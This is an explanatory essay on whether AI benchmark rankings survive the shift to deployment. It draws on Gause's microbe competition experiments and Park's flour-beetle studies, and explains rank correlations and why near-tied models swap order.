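# Do AI model rankings survive a change of conditions? Gause's competition experiments and the shift from benchmark to deployment

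## What is being compared, and in what terms

Developers, journalists and buyers compare AI models by benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The models' scores determine their ranking. Strictly, a ranking applies only to the conditions of the test, meaning everything the testers held fixed while they compared the models: the questions, the wording of the prompts, the software around each model and the time allowed. A buyer who picks the top model then runs it on other questions, inside other software, for people who phrase their requests in ways the testers didn't anticipate. Any such difference between the test and the use is a deployment shift. The question is whether the top model is still the best choice after that shift.

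Biologists faced a similar question in the 1930s. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause reported growing pairs of competing microbes in closely controlled cultures. He noted that one species could drive out the other completely, and that the winner could change with the conditions.

People choose AI models by ranking, up to a point. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, policy or product work, or had decided against using them. The interviewees were comfortable comparing models by score, but they used scores mostly to rule models out, and a high score was not enough to secure deployment. Some had built internal tests because the public ones were too far from their actual use. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but Hardt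 (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the usual criticisms of benchmarking. Governments have an interest too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards institute, NIST, asked business decision-makers and procurement specialists to comment on its draft guidance.

Evaluators use the term external validity for whether results obtained under test conditions carry over to real-world ones. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, gives this definition. It says evaluators should design a protocol that covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the models and how to score the responses. The protocol should allow a meaningful comparison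 between models and resemble the intended use as far as is practical. These two aims can conflict, because a tight protocol makes the comparison fair but also ties it to that protocol. Gause's precision limited his results in the same way. He replaced the liquid in his tubes every 24 hours to return the medium to what he called a "standard state", and his results describe competition in that state.

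### Two claims in one account

Competitive exclusion is the complete displacement of one species by another that lives on the same limited resource. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He argued that if two populations do not interbreed, share a territory, and occupy the same niche, meaning that they make their living in the same way, then the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually be the only one left. Ecologists often attach Gause's name to the principle, a practice Hardin traced to British ecologists and a meeting they held in 1944.

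To make the result intuitive, Hardin described a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. This levy stands for the limits of food and shelter. Because it is proportional, it doesn't change the ratio of the second account to the first, but the difference in interest multiplies that ratio by 1.0201/1.02 each year. The second depositor eventually owns everything, although at these rates the ratio takes about 7,000 years to double.

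A common textbook account of Gause's work, repeated without a source, is that two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, competed for food in his cultures, and *P. aurelia* drove *P. caudatum* to extinction. In this account, Gause could still save *P. caudatum* by changing the food and water, so his law holds only in a constant environment.

That account merges two claims that have little to do with each other. One is that the winner depends on which constant environment the experimenter chooses. In the bank analogy, the two rates are permanently reversed at a second branch, so the other depositor ends up with the money there. Gause himself wrote that nature contains many niches with different conditions, and that a species that displaces its competitor in one niche may be at a disadvantage in another, where the competitor will displace it just as completely. In *The influence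 of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) gave a reason to expect this of their two species. *P. caudatum* has the advantage if rapid use of food decides the contest, and *P. aurelia* has it if resistance to waste products does. This claim doesn't require any environment to vary over time. Under it, a change of conditions changes which species is excluded but doesn't let both survive.

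The other claim is that one species excludes another only if the environment stays constant for long enough. Suppose the bank has a single branch, and the manager swaps the two interest rates every January. The ratio between the accounts then returns to its starting value every two years, so neither depositor can keep pulling ahead. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why dozens of species of drifting algae share the same water and the same few nutrients. He compared the time $t_c$ that one species needs to replace another under constant conditions with the time $t_e$ that the environment takes to change significantly.

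- If $t_c$ is much shorter than $t_e$, exclusion finishes before anything changes. Hutchinson put laboratory animals under controlled conditions here.
- If the two times are similar, the populations never reach equilibrium, and several species can persist. He expected this of plankton.
- If $t_c$ is much longer than $t_e$, exclusion goes ahead anyway, in a changing environment whose full range each competitor must be able to survive. His examples were birds and mammals.

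The claim that exclusion happens "only where the environment is constant" is therefore too strong. Slow change leaves enough time for one competitor to exclude the other, and according to Hutchinson, rapid change need not prevent exclusion either. Later theory still allows that change between these extremes can let competitors coexist. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (2018) cites experiments and models in which fluctuations over time help them do so.

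Each claim yields a prediction about AI models. If the winner depends on the medium, two models can stand in one order on a benchmark and in the opposite order in some particular use, and both orders will hold up when somebody repeats the measurement. Write $s(A,E)$ for the score of model $A$ under conditions $E$. The prediction is that there are models and conditions for which

$$s(A,E_1) > s(B,E_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(A,E_2) < s(B,E_2).$$

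Gause's remark about niches implies only that a ranking can reverse when conditions change. A buyer also needs to know how often this happens, because a ranking that reverses in one shift out of a hundred is a good guide and one that reverses in one out of three is a poor one.

If exclusion takes time, the prediction is that no ranking will settle while conditions keep changing, as they do when the mix of requests drifts and engineers keep updating the surrounding software. Hutchinson's $t_c$ has no exact counterpart for models, since a test may take hours and nothing has to die out. The closest equivalent is perhaps the time a buyer needs to collect enough results to tell two models apart, and to switch. If the work changes much more slowly than that, the buyer can measure again, and if it changes much faster, it makes sense to rank the models by their average over the whole mix. The intermediate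 case is harder because each new ranking is out of date at about the moment somebody finishes it.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison between microbes and models, and it has a weakness. Microbes in a tube compete for the same food, while each model on an ordinary benchmark is tested alone and gets the same score whichever other models are tested. A benchmark is closer to a row of tubes in which each species grows by itself. Gause warned that in some of his experiments superiority in the mixed culture "did not simply reflect the properties of these species taken independently". The dependence of relative performance on conditions can carry over to AI, but the mechanism by which one species displaces another does not.

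Hardin pointed out that if two similar species go on living together, a believer in competitive exclusion can always conclude that their niches differ in some unnoticed way, so no observation can count against the principle. The claim that AI rankings depend on conditions can be protected in the same way. If the ranking changes, one can say that the conditions changed, and if it stays the same, one can say that they didn't change enough. To avoid this, an investigator has to specify the change in conditions before looking at the new ranking. This is a good reason to trust a planned retest on new questions more than a story about a model that disappointed somebody at work.

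### A fall in scores and a change of order

A model that scored 90 on the benchmark and 75 at work has let its buyer down. That alone is no reason to wish for a different model, because the others may have done worse. Take three invented models and three invented uses:

| | Benchmark | Support desk | Contract review | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 75 | 62 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 62 | 75 | 62 |
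| Model C | 70 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Average | 80 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Kendall's tau with the benchmark | | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Spearman's rho with the benchmark | | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

At the support desk, every score drops but the order stays the same, so the buyer of A chose correctly. In contract review, A and B swap places, and in translation the whole ranking is reversed. The average fall is nearly 18 points in all three, so readers can't infer the order from the size of the fall.

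Whether a ranking survives a change of conditions depends on how unevenly the models' scores fall. If model A leads model B by 10 points on the benchmark, and A loses 15 points at the support desk while B loses 18, A's lead grows to 13. If A loses 28 points in contract review and B loses only 5, B moves 13 points ahead, because the 23-point difference in their losses is larger than A's original lead. Statisticians call the uneven part interaction, which is the part of a score that comes from how well one model suits one set of conditions, beyond the model's average strength and the conditions' average difficulty. Without interaction, all the scores fall by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same even if the drop is large.

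The last two rows of the table are rank correlations, numbers from −1 to 1 for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau works by pairs. Count the pairs of models that stand in the same order in both rankings ($C$), subtract the pairs that stand in opposite orders ($D$), and divide by the number of pairs among $n$ models:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

For contract review, A–C and B–C keep their order and A–B does not, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the number of places $d$ that each model has moved:

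$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here A and B have each moved one place and C none, so rho is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Tau for the same two rankings is 0.33, so a reader who compares a tau from one study with a rho from another can easily mistake a difference between the measures for a difference in how well the rankings agree.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) uses tau to compare the rankings produced by different random samples of a benchmark's questions. It treats an average above 0.7 as high stability and one between 0.5 and 0.7 as moderate. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.7 means that 15 per cent of pairs have swapped. That may be good enough for a survey of the field, but it is less so for a buyer choosing between two models. The chance that those two have swapped is roughly one in seven, and higher if they are close.

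A rank correlation from only a few models deserves little weight. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess produces a perfect tau one time in six. The uncertainty shrinks slowly as more models are added. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), gathers published correlations and adds 95 per cent confidence intervals. One correlation of −0.13, from 13 agents, has an interval from about −0.64 to +0.45, which is compatible with anything from a fairly strong reversal to moderate agreement. Another, 0.69 from 20 agents, has an interval from 0.35 to 0.87.

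### Why near-ties swap by chance

Two models of nearly equal strength will sometimes swap ranks even when conditions stay the same. Suppose model A can answer 80 per cent of all questions of a certain kind and model B 79 per cent, and each gets its own random draw of 1,000 such questions. The true gap is 1 point, but the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of the error due to luck in the draw, is about 1.8 points. B will therefore come out ahead in roughly 29 per cent of such tests. If B's true rate were 70 per cent, it would come out ahead in about one test in ten million. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it.

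NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for evaluation, separates two quantities that a single score tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimating generalized accuracy adds uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. Generalized accuracy still covers only similar questions, so it doesn't account for a further shift to deployment conditions.

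Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how often nearly tied models change order when they are scored on only half of a benchmark's questions. They used the recorded answers of between 204 and 673 language models on each of five benchmarks, and picked out pairs from different model families that scored within one percentage point of each other. They then rescored the same answers on random halves of the questions, matched to the full benchmark by topic and difficulty. In the median random half, 11.4 per cent of these pairs changed order on HellaSwag and 34.7 per cent on WinoGrande, both tests of common-sense reasoning, with the other three benchmarks in between.

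Zheng and Yang call any such flip a rank reversal. For the comparison with Gause, it is more useful to reserve the term for changes in which of two competitors is better that go beyond what chance explains. Zheng and Yang's main test shows how to look for these. They built another half from the questions that least favoured any one model family, and compared its flips with those in the random halves. The overall rankings barely changed, with tau between 0.90 and 0.95 against the full benchmark. But among the near-ties, 30.9 to 47.1 per cent of pairs flipped on four of the five benchmarks, 17 to 29 percentage points more than in the random halves. On WinoGrande, 33.8 per cent flipped, slightly fewer than in the random halves, so chance is enough to account for those flips.

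## Gause's experiments: when the winner stayed the same and when it changed

Luck had little to do with Gause's main result, although it can decide a contest between two nearly tied models. Gause put equal numbers of *Paramecium aurelia* and *P. caudatum* into each of three tubes. Sixteen days later, according to the raw counts in his appendix, the sample from one tube contained 370 *P. aurelia* and 60 *P. caudatum*, another contained 350 and 40, and the third contained 370 and 65.

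Gause followed a strict routine to get results this uniform. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of Osterhout's medium, a weak salt solution with no food in it, and stood in a moist incubator at 26°C. As food, he grew the bacterium *Bacillus pyocyaneus* on separate plates and added one standard loopful to every 10 cubic centimetres of the solution. The bacteria don't multiply in this solution, so the paramecia got a fixed ration. He started each tube with 20 individuals of one species, or with 20 of each of two species.

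Every day Gause stirred the culture, took out half a cubic centimetre, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the remaining animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh medium with a new ration of bacteria. Every other day he also rinsed the animals in clean salt solution to remove waste. The daily sample was a tenth of the culture, so each count removed about a tenth of the animals. Once the animals were using all the food, this removal was the main thing that made room for new growth.

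He ran 21 such tubes for 25 days. He grew *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum* and *Stylonychia pustulata*, another single-celled pond animal, each alone and in every pair.

### Three media, one winner

When the two species of *Paramecium* competed in Osterhout's medium, both grew on unused food for about eight days. After that, all the food was in use, and *P. aurelia* increased by displacing *P. caudatum*.

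On day 8 of the experiment, which species led depended on whether they were compared by number or by volume. The average sample that day held 221 *P. aurelia* and 124 *P. caudatum*. But *P. aurelia* has about 0.39 times the volume of *P. caudatum*, so the 221 *P. aurelia* were equal in volume to only about 86 *P. caudatum*, and *P. caudatum* led by volume. A day later *P. aurelia* led on both measures, and it kept the lead.

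Gause wanted to know why it won, so he simplified the conditions further. Osterhout's medium was slightly acid, with an unstable pH around 6.8, while his wild cultures were near 8.0. He added a buffer to hold the medium at 8.0. Animals kept for a long time in the old medium could not stand a sudden transfer, so he isolated new lines from the wild stock. He also cut the ration of bacteria by using a smaller loop, and ran the experiment in both a "one-loop" medium and a "half-loop" medium with half as much food.

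The table gives the average number of animals per sample in the mixed cultures, with *P. aurelia* first and *P. caudatum* second.

| Medium | Day 4 | Day 8 | Day 16 | Day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterhout's | 58 / 29 | 221 / 124 | 363 / 55 | 350 / 20 |
| Buffered, one loop | 144 / 52 | 240 / 40 | 294 / 9 | – |
| Buffered, half loop | 141 / 24 | 162 / 21 | 220 / 0 | – |

*P. aurelia* won every time, even though Gause changed the acidity, the amount of food and the individual animals. He wrote that competition under his conditions had always ended with one species "entirely displaced". His counts show that *P. aurelia* was winning, but not that it always displaced *P. caudatum* entirely. *P. caudatum* reached zero only in the half-loop medium, and a sample of one tenth can miss the last few survivors. In Osterhout's medium, *P. caudatum* was clearly losing, but the final sample implies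 that about 200 were still alive in a tube after 25 days.

When grown separately, the two species nearly tied in one medium and differed widely in another, but the same species won the mixed cultures in both. In Osterhout's medium, *P. aurelia* alone accumulated only slightly more volume than *P. caudatum* alone. In the half-loop medium, *P. aurelia* reached 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. Doubling the ration roughly doubled these totals, to 195 and 137, which showed Gause that food limited growth.

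*S. pustulata* lost to both species of *Paramecium*, so the three competitors ranked consistently in Osterhout's medium, with *P. aurelia* first, *P. caudatum* second and *S. pustulata* last.

### Different scores, and then a different order

Gause's experiments with yeast show how much scores can change while the ranking stays the same. He grew brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, and a slower-growing yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*, in sugary liquid that he did not renew. Growth stopped when the alcohol the cells produced began to kill their young buds.

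In 1931, when each yeast grew alone, brewer's yeast reached a volume of 13.0 units and the slower yeast reached 5.8. The next year Gause made the medium from a different batch of dry beer yeast, and the volumes roughly halved, to 6.25 and 3.0. But the two species' effects on each other barely changed. In 1931 a unit of the slower yeast held back brewer's yeast 3.15 times as much as a unit of brewer's yeast did, and in 1932 the figure was 3.05. For the effect of brewer's yeast on the slower yeast, the figures were 0.44 and 0.40.

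Air affected the two yeasts much less evenly. With a little more oxygen, the growth rate of brewer's yeast rose from 0.215 to 0.288 per hour, while the slower yeast's rose from 0.044 to 0.189. The lead shrank from nearly five to one to about three to two. Despite this large interaction, brewer's yeast initially had a big enough lead to stay ahead in both growth rate and final volume when each grew alone.

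Oxygen also affected whether Gause could predict the result of competition from the properties of each yeast grown separately. With more air he could, because the slower yeast produced 1.25 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as brewer's yeast, and its effect on brewer's yeast was also 1.25. Without the extra air he couldn't, because the slower yeast produced 2.08 times as much alcohol but had 3.05 times the effect. Gause suspected that other waste products were involved.

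The order did change in some of his earliest cultures of protozoa. These contained *P. caudatum* and *Stylonychia mytilus*, a relative of the species in the later tubes, in a broth of boiled oatmeal. For one version he poured off the clear liquid, sterilized it, added a single species of bacterium and later diluted it. He calculated that each *Stylonychia* then took up as much of *Paramecium*'s room for growth as 5.5 *Paramecium* would, while each *Paramecium* took up only as much of *Stylonychia*'s room as 0.12 *Stylonychia* would. In the other version, a denser broth that still had some sediment and contained various wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly suppressed *Stylonychia*, and *Stylonychia* had almost no effect on *Paramecium*.

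That result reverses which species suppresses the other, but it doesn't show a reversal of which one dies out. Gause didn't renew the broth in these tubes. Both populations grew until the conditions stopped them and then began to die off, so there was no long second stage in which one species could replace the other.

Gause calculated these coefficients from counts of individuals, without correcting for their size. If one *Stylonychia* merely ate as much as 5.5 *Paramecium*, each *Paramecium* would have 1/5.5, or 0.18, of the effect of a *Stylonychia*, which isn't very far from the 0.12 he calculated. Much of the imbalance in the first broth could therefore come from how much each species ate. That alone doesn't explain why the imbalance reversed in the second broth. The second broth differed in both its density and its bacteria, so nobody can tell from these cultures which difference caused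 the reversal.

Gause treated the reversal as a product of what he called an "alchemical stage" of research, rather than as a discovery. At that stage, poor control of the medium made the results look completely arbitrary, so he developed the salt solution and the measured ration to get past it. This was a sensible way to study the mechanism of competition, but it meant that his cleanest data came from a narrow range of conditions, chosen partly because they gave regular results.

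### The bacterium that stayed the same

Gause varied the acidity, the quantity of food and the lines of *Paramecium* across his three later media, but he used the same bacterium, *B. pyocyaneus*, as food throughout. He reported that its waste products inhibited *P. caudatum*, and he thought that *P. aurelia*'s resistance to them explained its better growth in the buffered medium.

The evidence came from the work with Nastukova and Alpatov on conditioned media, meaning liquid that organisms have already altered with their waste. Without *B. pyocyaneus*, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*. This reversed the order in the half-loop medium, which contained that bacterium and in which *P. caudatum* had grown at 0.79 per day and *P. aurelia* at 1.12. *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better, so there was a trade-off between growth rate and waste tolerance.

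Agreement among the three media is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the result did not depend on one particular acidity or ration, but all three media used the same bacterium, so they could not show whether the result depended on it. Tests of AI models can have the same weakness. If someone reruns a benchmark with new questions, wording and time limits, but always in the same software, the ranking may stay the same each time and still depend on the software.

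In his book, Gause changed both the chemistry of the water and the amount of food, and *P. caudatum* still lost. Its handicap in growth disappeared when one kind of bacterium was absent. The textbook account, in which Gause saved *P. caudatum* by changing the food and water, is therefore only partly right, because the absence of that bacterium was a more specific change of food than the account suggests.

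Gause and colleagues concluded only that the winner depends on which of the two strengths is decisive. Neither this conclusion nor Gause's summary of the work in his book includes a culture in which *P. caudatum* eliminated *P. aurelia*. It is reasonable to infer from *P. caudatum*'s faster growth that it would do so in the right medium, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the victories of *P. aurelia*, which Gause documented with daily counts.

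The story of a rescue may have been mixed up with another experiment. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, a textbook page, describes tubes with both bacteria and yeast as food, in which *P. caudatum* died out alongside *P. aurelia* but survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan, Gause's explanation was that *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* were both competing for the bacteria. The competitor had changed between the two cases. For a buyer of AI models, the equivalent would be to replace the rival model, which would not show how the original two compare in a new use.

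### Why the faster grower won

Gause analysed his cultures with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed the mathematics of interacting species in the 1920s. Let $N_1$ be the volume of *P. aurelia* in a tube and $N_2$ the volume of *P. caudatum*:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = b_1 N_1\,\frac{K_1 - (N_1 + \alpha N_2)}{K_1}, \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = b_2 N_2\,\frac{K_2 - (N_2 + \beta N_1)}{K_2}.$$

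Here $b$ is a species' growth rate in a nearly empty tube, and $K$ is its capacity, the volume at which it stops growing when it has the tube to itself. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the effect of one unit of *P. caudatum* on the growth of *P. aurelia*, relative to the effect of one more unit of *P. aurelia*, and $\beta$ is the corresponding effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum*. Each fraction is the share of a species' capacity that is still free, and it shrinks as either population grows.

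The outcome usually depends on whether a few individuals of one species can increase in a tube that the other has filled. *P. aurelia* can do so if $K_1 > \alpha K_2$, and *P. caudatum* can if $K_2 > \beta K_1$. If only one can, it eliminates the other. If both can, they coexist. If neither can, whichever species has a large enough head start wins.

For the half-loop medium Gause estimated these values:

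| | *P. aurelia* | *P. caudatum* |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, $K$ (units of volume) | 105 | 64 |
| Growth rate, $b$ (per day) | 1.1244 | 0.7944 |
| Time to double in an uncrowded tube | about 15 hours | about 21 hours |

Gause calculated the two coefficients from the food supply. The same ration supports 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, so a unit of *P. caudatum* must eat 105/64, or 1.64, times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. That gives $\alpha = 1.64$ and its reciprocal, $\beta = 0.61$.

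As a check, Gause took the mixed culture on day 5, when he put the volumes at about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. In equivalents of *P. aurelia*, the total is 65 + (25 × 1.64) = 106, almost exactly the capacity of 105, so the animals were evidently using all the food by then. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the appendix has no count of *P. caudatum* for that day, and the 25 presumably comes from the curve he drew through the neighbouring points.

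These figures turn out to give neither species an advantage in capacity. With $\alpha = 1.64$, the hindrance from a full population of *P. caudatum* is 1.64 × 64 = 105, which equals the capacity of *P. aurelia*. The other comparison, 0.61 × 105 = 64, is a tie as well. The equations then reduce to

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = b_1 N_1 (1-u), \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = b_2 N_2 (1-u), \qquad u = \frac{N_1}{105} + \frac{N_2}{64},$$

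where $u$ is the share of the food that the two populations are using between them. The same crowding slows both species, and both stop growing when $u$ reaches 1, whatever the mixture happens to be at that moment. If nobody disturbed a tube that started with 20 animals of each species, *P. aurelia* would end up with a little under half of the food and *P. caudatum* with the rest, and they would stay that way. The tie is a product of Gause's method. He derived both coefficients from the two capacities, on the assumption that competition was only about food.

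The daily sample breaks the tie. The calculation from here on is not Gause's, though most of the numbers are. Removing a tenth of each population every day is equivalent to a steady loss at a rate of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 per day. A population then grows only while $b(1-u)$ is greater than 0.105, so it stops growing when

$$u = 1 - \frac{0.105}{b}.$$

This limit is 0.91 for *P. aurelia* and 0.87 for *P. caudatum*. *P. caudatum* starts to shrink when the two populations are using 87 per cent of the food, but *P. aurelia* can keep growing until they are using 91 per cent, so it crowds *P. caudatum* past its limit.

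The same thing happens over a single day. After Gause takes his sample, an established population of *P. aurelia* has to grow by 11 per cent to make up the loss. In that time *P. caudatum* grows by less than 8 per cent, so it ends the day about 3 per cent smaller than it began. Gause reasoned similarly, concluding from the equations that *P. aurelia* gained more from each thinning, "primarily owing to its high coefficient of multiplication".

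The model predicts the right winner but makes the decline of *P. caudatum* much too slow. At the predicted loss of 3 per cent a day, the population would take about 22 days to halve. In the half-loop cultures, its count fell from 24 on day 4 to 3 on day 15, which is about 17 per cent a day. Gause declined to use the equations for the speed of displacement and said that this needed more research. If $\beta$ were about 0.74 instead of 0.61, the predicted decline would match the observed one. But *P. aurelia* would then win even without the daily sample, because it would be holding *P. caudatum* back in some way beyond eating the food. Something other than food probably affected the result in those tubes, and differences in growth rate may have been only part of the reason for it. The capacities are also approximate, because Gause measured them in cultures that he was sampling every day and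 did not correct for this.

Gause had trouble with fixed coefficients from the start. During the first days of a mixed culture, *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum* grow, apparently because a somewhat denser population of paramecia suited the supply of bacteria better. To fit this, he set $\beta$ to about −1 at first and switched to the food-based value on the second day. Because he could adjust the coefficient along the way, the curve was not a severe test of the theory.

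Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, did better with modern software, fitting the equations closely to Gause's data from Osterhout's medium with a single fixed set of values. They found that each species suppressed the other. They also noted that the equations assume no specific mechanism and can approximate almost any mechanism near equilibrium. A close fit therefore supports the claim that the two species competed, but does not show whether food, waste or something else decided the outcome.

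The fitted values also apply only to the medium they came from. Mühlbauer and colleagues put the capacity of *P. caudatum* at about 202 units in Osterhout's medium, compared with Gause's 64 in the half-loop medium. Predicting the winner in a new medium therefore requires measuring the species again there or knowing how the change will affect each of them.

Suppose the new medium swapped the two species' growth rates and changed nothing else. *P. caudatum* could then grow until the two populations together were using 91 per cent of the food, and *P. aurelia* only until they were using 87 per cent, so *P. caudatum* would win despite its much smaller capacity. This is a crude version of removing *B. pyocyaneus*. Removing it did put *P. caudatum* ahead in growth rate, but there is no reason to think it swapped the two rates exactly.

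It also leaves out the other half of the trade-off, *P. aurelia*'s better resistance to waste. A rough way to include this is to assume that crowding and the resulting waste slow *P. caudatum* 10 per cent more than they slow *P. aurelia*, though the 10 per cent is an invented figure. *P. caudatum* then stops growing at its old level divided by 1.1. The last two columns give the share of the food in use when each species stops growing.

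| Assumptions | Removed per day | *P. aurelia* | *P. caudatum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gause's growth rates | none | 100% | 100% |
| Gause's growth rates | 10% | 91% | 87% |
| Growth rates exchanged | 10% | 87% | 91% |
| Exchanged, and *P. caudatum* more sensitive to crowding | 10% | 87% | 82% |
| Exchanged, and *P. caudatum* more sensitive to crowding | 30% | 55% | 62% |

The species with the higher limit wins. The last two rows use the same animals and medium, and differ only in the size of the daily sample. A small sample favours *P. aurelia* because it leaves the tube crowded and dirty, while a large one favours the faster grower, *P. caudatum*, because it keeps opening up clean space. The winner changes when the experimenter removes about 18 per cent a day.

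Gause measured his populations by taking samples, and in this model the size of the sample alone can determine which species wins. If each sample were a tenth of the culture, *P. aurelia* would win every time the experiment was repeated, whereas *P. caudatum* would win every time if each sample were a third.

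## Later experiments on competition in altered and fluctuating environments

Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, kept two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *T. confusum*, in vials of flour and yeast, which served as both food and home. According to Griesemer (1988), in *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology*, Park sifted out the beetles every 30 days through cloths of different mesh, counted them by sex and stage of life, and returned them all to fresh flour. Some cultures ran for five years. Because Park put every beetle back, the size of a sample could not determine which species won, whereas it might have in Gause's tubes.

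The monthly change of flour could still have affected Park's results. Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021), in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, note that the beetles' secretions build up in old flour and suppress egg-laying. The results therefore describe competition in fairly clean flour.

Park deliberately chose two closely related species. According to *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003), he took the idea from Darwin, who expected the struggle to be most severe between species of the same genus. Park's experiments are therefore more like a choice between two leading models than one between a leading model and a much weaker one.

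### Six climates and a parasite

In the series he published in 1954, Park combined three temperatures with two levels of humidity. He started the cultures at one beetle per gram of flour, and grew each species both alone and with the other. The beetles couldn't leave the vial and had too little time to evolve different ways of life, so he took the extinction of one species as a sign that the two were competing. Griesemer reproduces the results.

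| Temperature and humidity | *T. castaneum* alone (average population) | *T. confusum* alone (average population) | Mixed cultures won by *T. castaneum* | Mixed cultures won by *T. confusum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C, 70% | 38 | 41 | 100% | 0% |
| 34°C, 30% | 10 | 24 | 10% | 90% |
| 29°C, 70% | 50 | 33 | 86% | 14% |
| 29°C, 30% | 19 | 30 | 13% | 87% |
| 24°C, 70% | 45 | 28 | 29% | 71% |
| 24°C, 30% | 3 | 26 | 0% | 100% |

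This is much better evidence of a reversal than anything in Gause's book. At 29°C, *T. castaneum* won 86 per cent of the cultures in moist air and 13 per cent in dry air, and only the humidity differed. Only the row for the coldest, driest climate gives little evidence about competition, because *T. castaneum* could barely survive there even without a rival.

Populations of each species raised alone show where the reversal came from. At 29°C, drying the air cut *T. castaneum* from 50 to 19 but *T. confusum* only from 33 to 30. At 24°C, it cut *T. castaneum* from 45 to 3 and *T. confusum* from 28 to 26. *T. castaneum* reached higher numbers than *T. confusum* in moist flour but lower numbers in dry flour, because dryness reduced *T. confusum* only slightly.

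In Park's earlier experiments, published in 1948, a parasite also changed which species usually survived. Hatcher and Dunn (2011), in *Parasites and competitors*, report that *T. castaneum* died out in 66 of 74 mixed cultures when the single-celled parasite *Adelina tribolii* was present. Without the parasite, *T. confusum* died out in 12 of 18. Park also kept each species alone, with and without the parasite, and concluded that the change occurred largely because the parasite killed more *T. castaneum* than *T. confusum*.

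The parasite clearly shifted the odds. It is less certain that *T. castaneum* was the stronger species without it, since evenly matched species would give *T. castaneum* at least 12 wins in 18 contests about 12 per cent of the time. The two warmer moist climates in the 1954 study provide firmer evidence that *T. castaneum* can be the stronger species.

In four of the six climates in Park's 1954 experiments, the species with the larger population when grown alone was also the usual winner in competition. Pointer and colleagues' summary of Park's work, that nobody can predict the winner from how well each species does alone, is therefore too strong for these figures. In a fifth climate, at 34°C and 70 per cent humidity, the two populations did not differ significantly and so gave no real prediction, although *T. castaneum* won every mixed culture. The prediction clearly failed at 24°C and 70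 per cent humidity, where *T. castaneum* reached 45 alone against 28 for *T. confusum* but lost 71 per cent of the contests. The populations grown alone were a useful guide to the winner, but they could not show in which climate that guide would fail, and the size of the gap between them was a poor guide to how one-sided the contest would be.

### Why the same climate had different winners

In four of the six climates, neither species won every time. At 24°C and 70 per cent humidity, two cultures set up in the same way would have different winners about 41 per cent of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29). An ecologist who ran only one culture in each climate could easily mistake this variation for an effect of climate.

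Part of the explanation is that these beetles eat each other's young. Edmunds and colleagues describe cannibalism as the main way the two species affect each other. Larvae and adults eat the eggs of both species, and adults also eat the pupae of both. A species that gets ahead by luck eats more of its rival's young, which puts it further ahead. In Gause's equations, this means neither species can increase when it is rare and the other is common, so a large enough head start decides which species wins. When there are only a few founders, a handful of early deaths can give one species that head start.

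In *Species competition*, Desharnais, Edmunds and colleagues tested whether chance births and deaths would be enough to produce mixed results like Park's. They built a model of two beetle species in which the number of eggs and the survival of each animal vary at random, and ran it thousands of times, always starting with four adults of each species. At one setting, species one always died out in the version without randomness. With randomness, species one died out in 50 per cent of runs and species two in 30 per cent, while both were still alive after nearly six simulated years in the other 20 per cent. The model shows that chance is a possible cause of mixed results like Park's, but doesn't establish that it was the actual cause.

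The geneticist I. Michael Lerner and his colleagues offered a different explanation in the 1960s. Each culture began with a small sample of beetles from a larger stock, and some samples may have happened to contain better genes for competing. If so, the winner was settled before the experiment started, and results that looked like luck came from an uncontrolled difference in conditions between seemingly identical vials. Griesemer points out that this was awkward for Park, who had controlled the climate, the food and the numbers, but not the genes of the founders.

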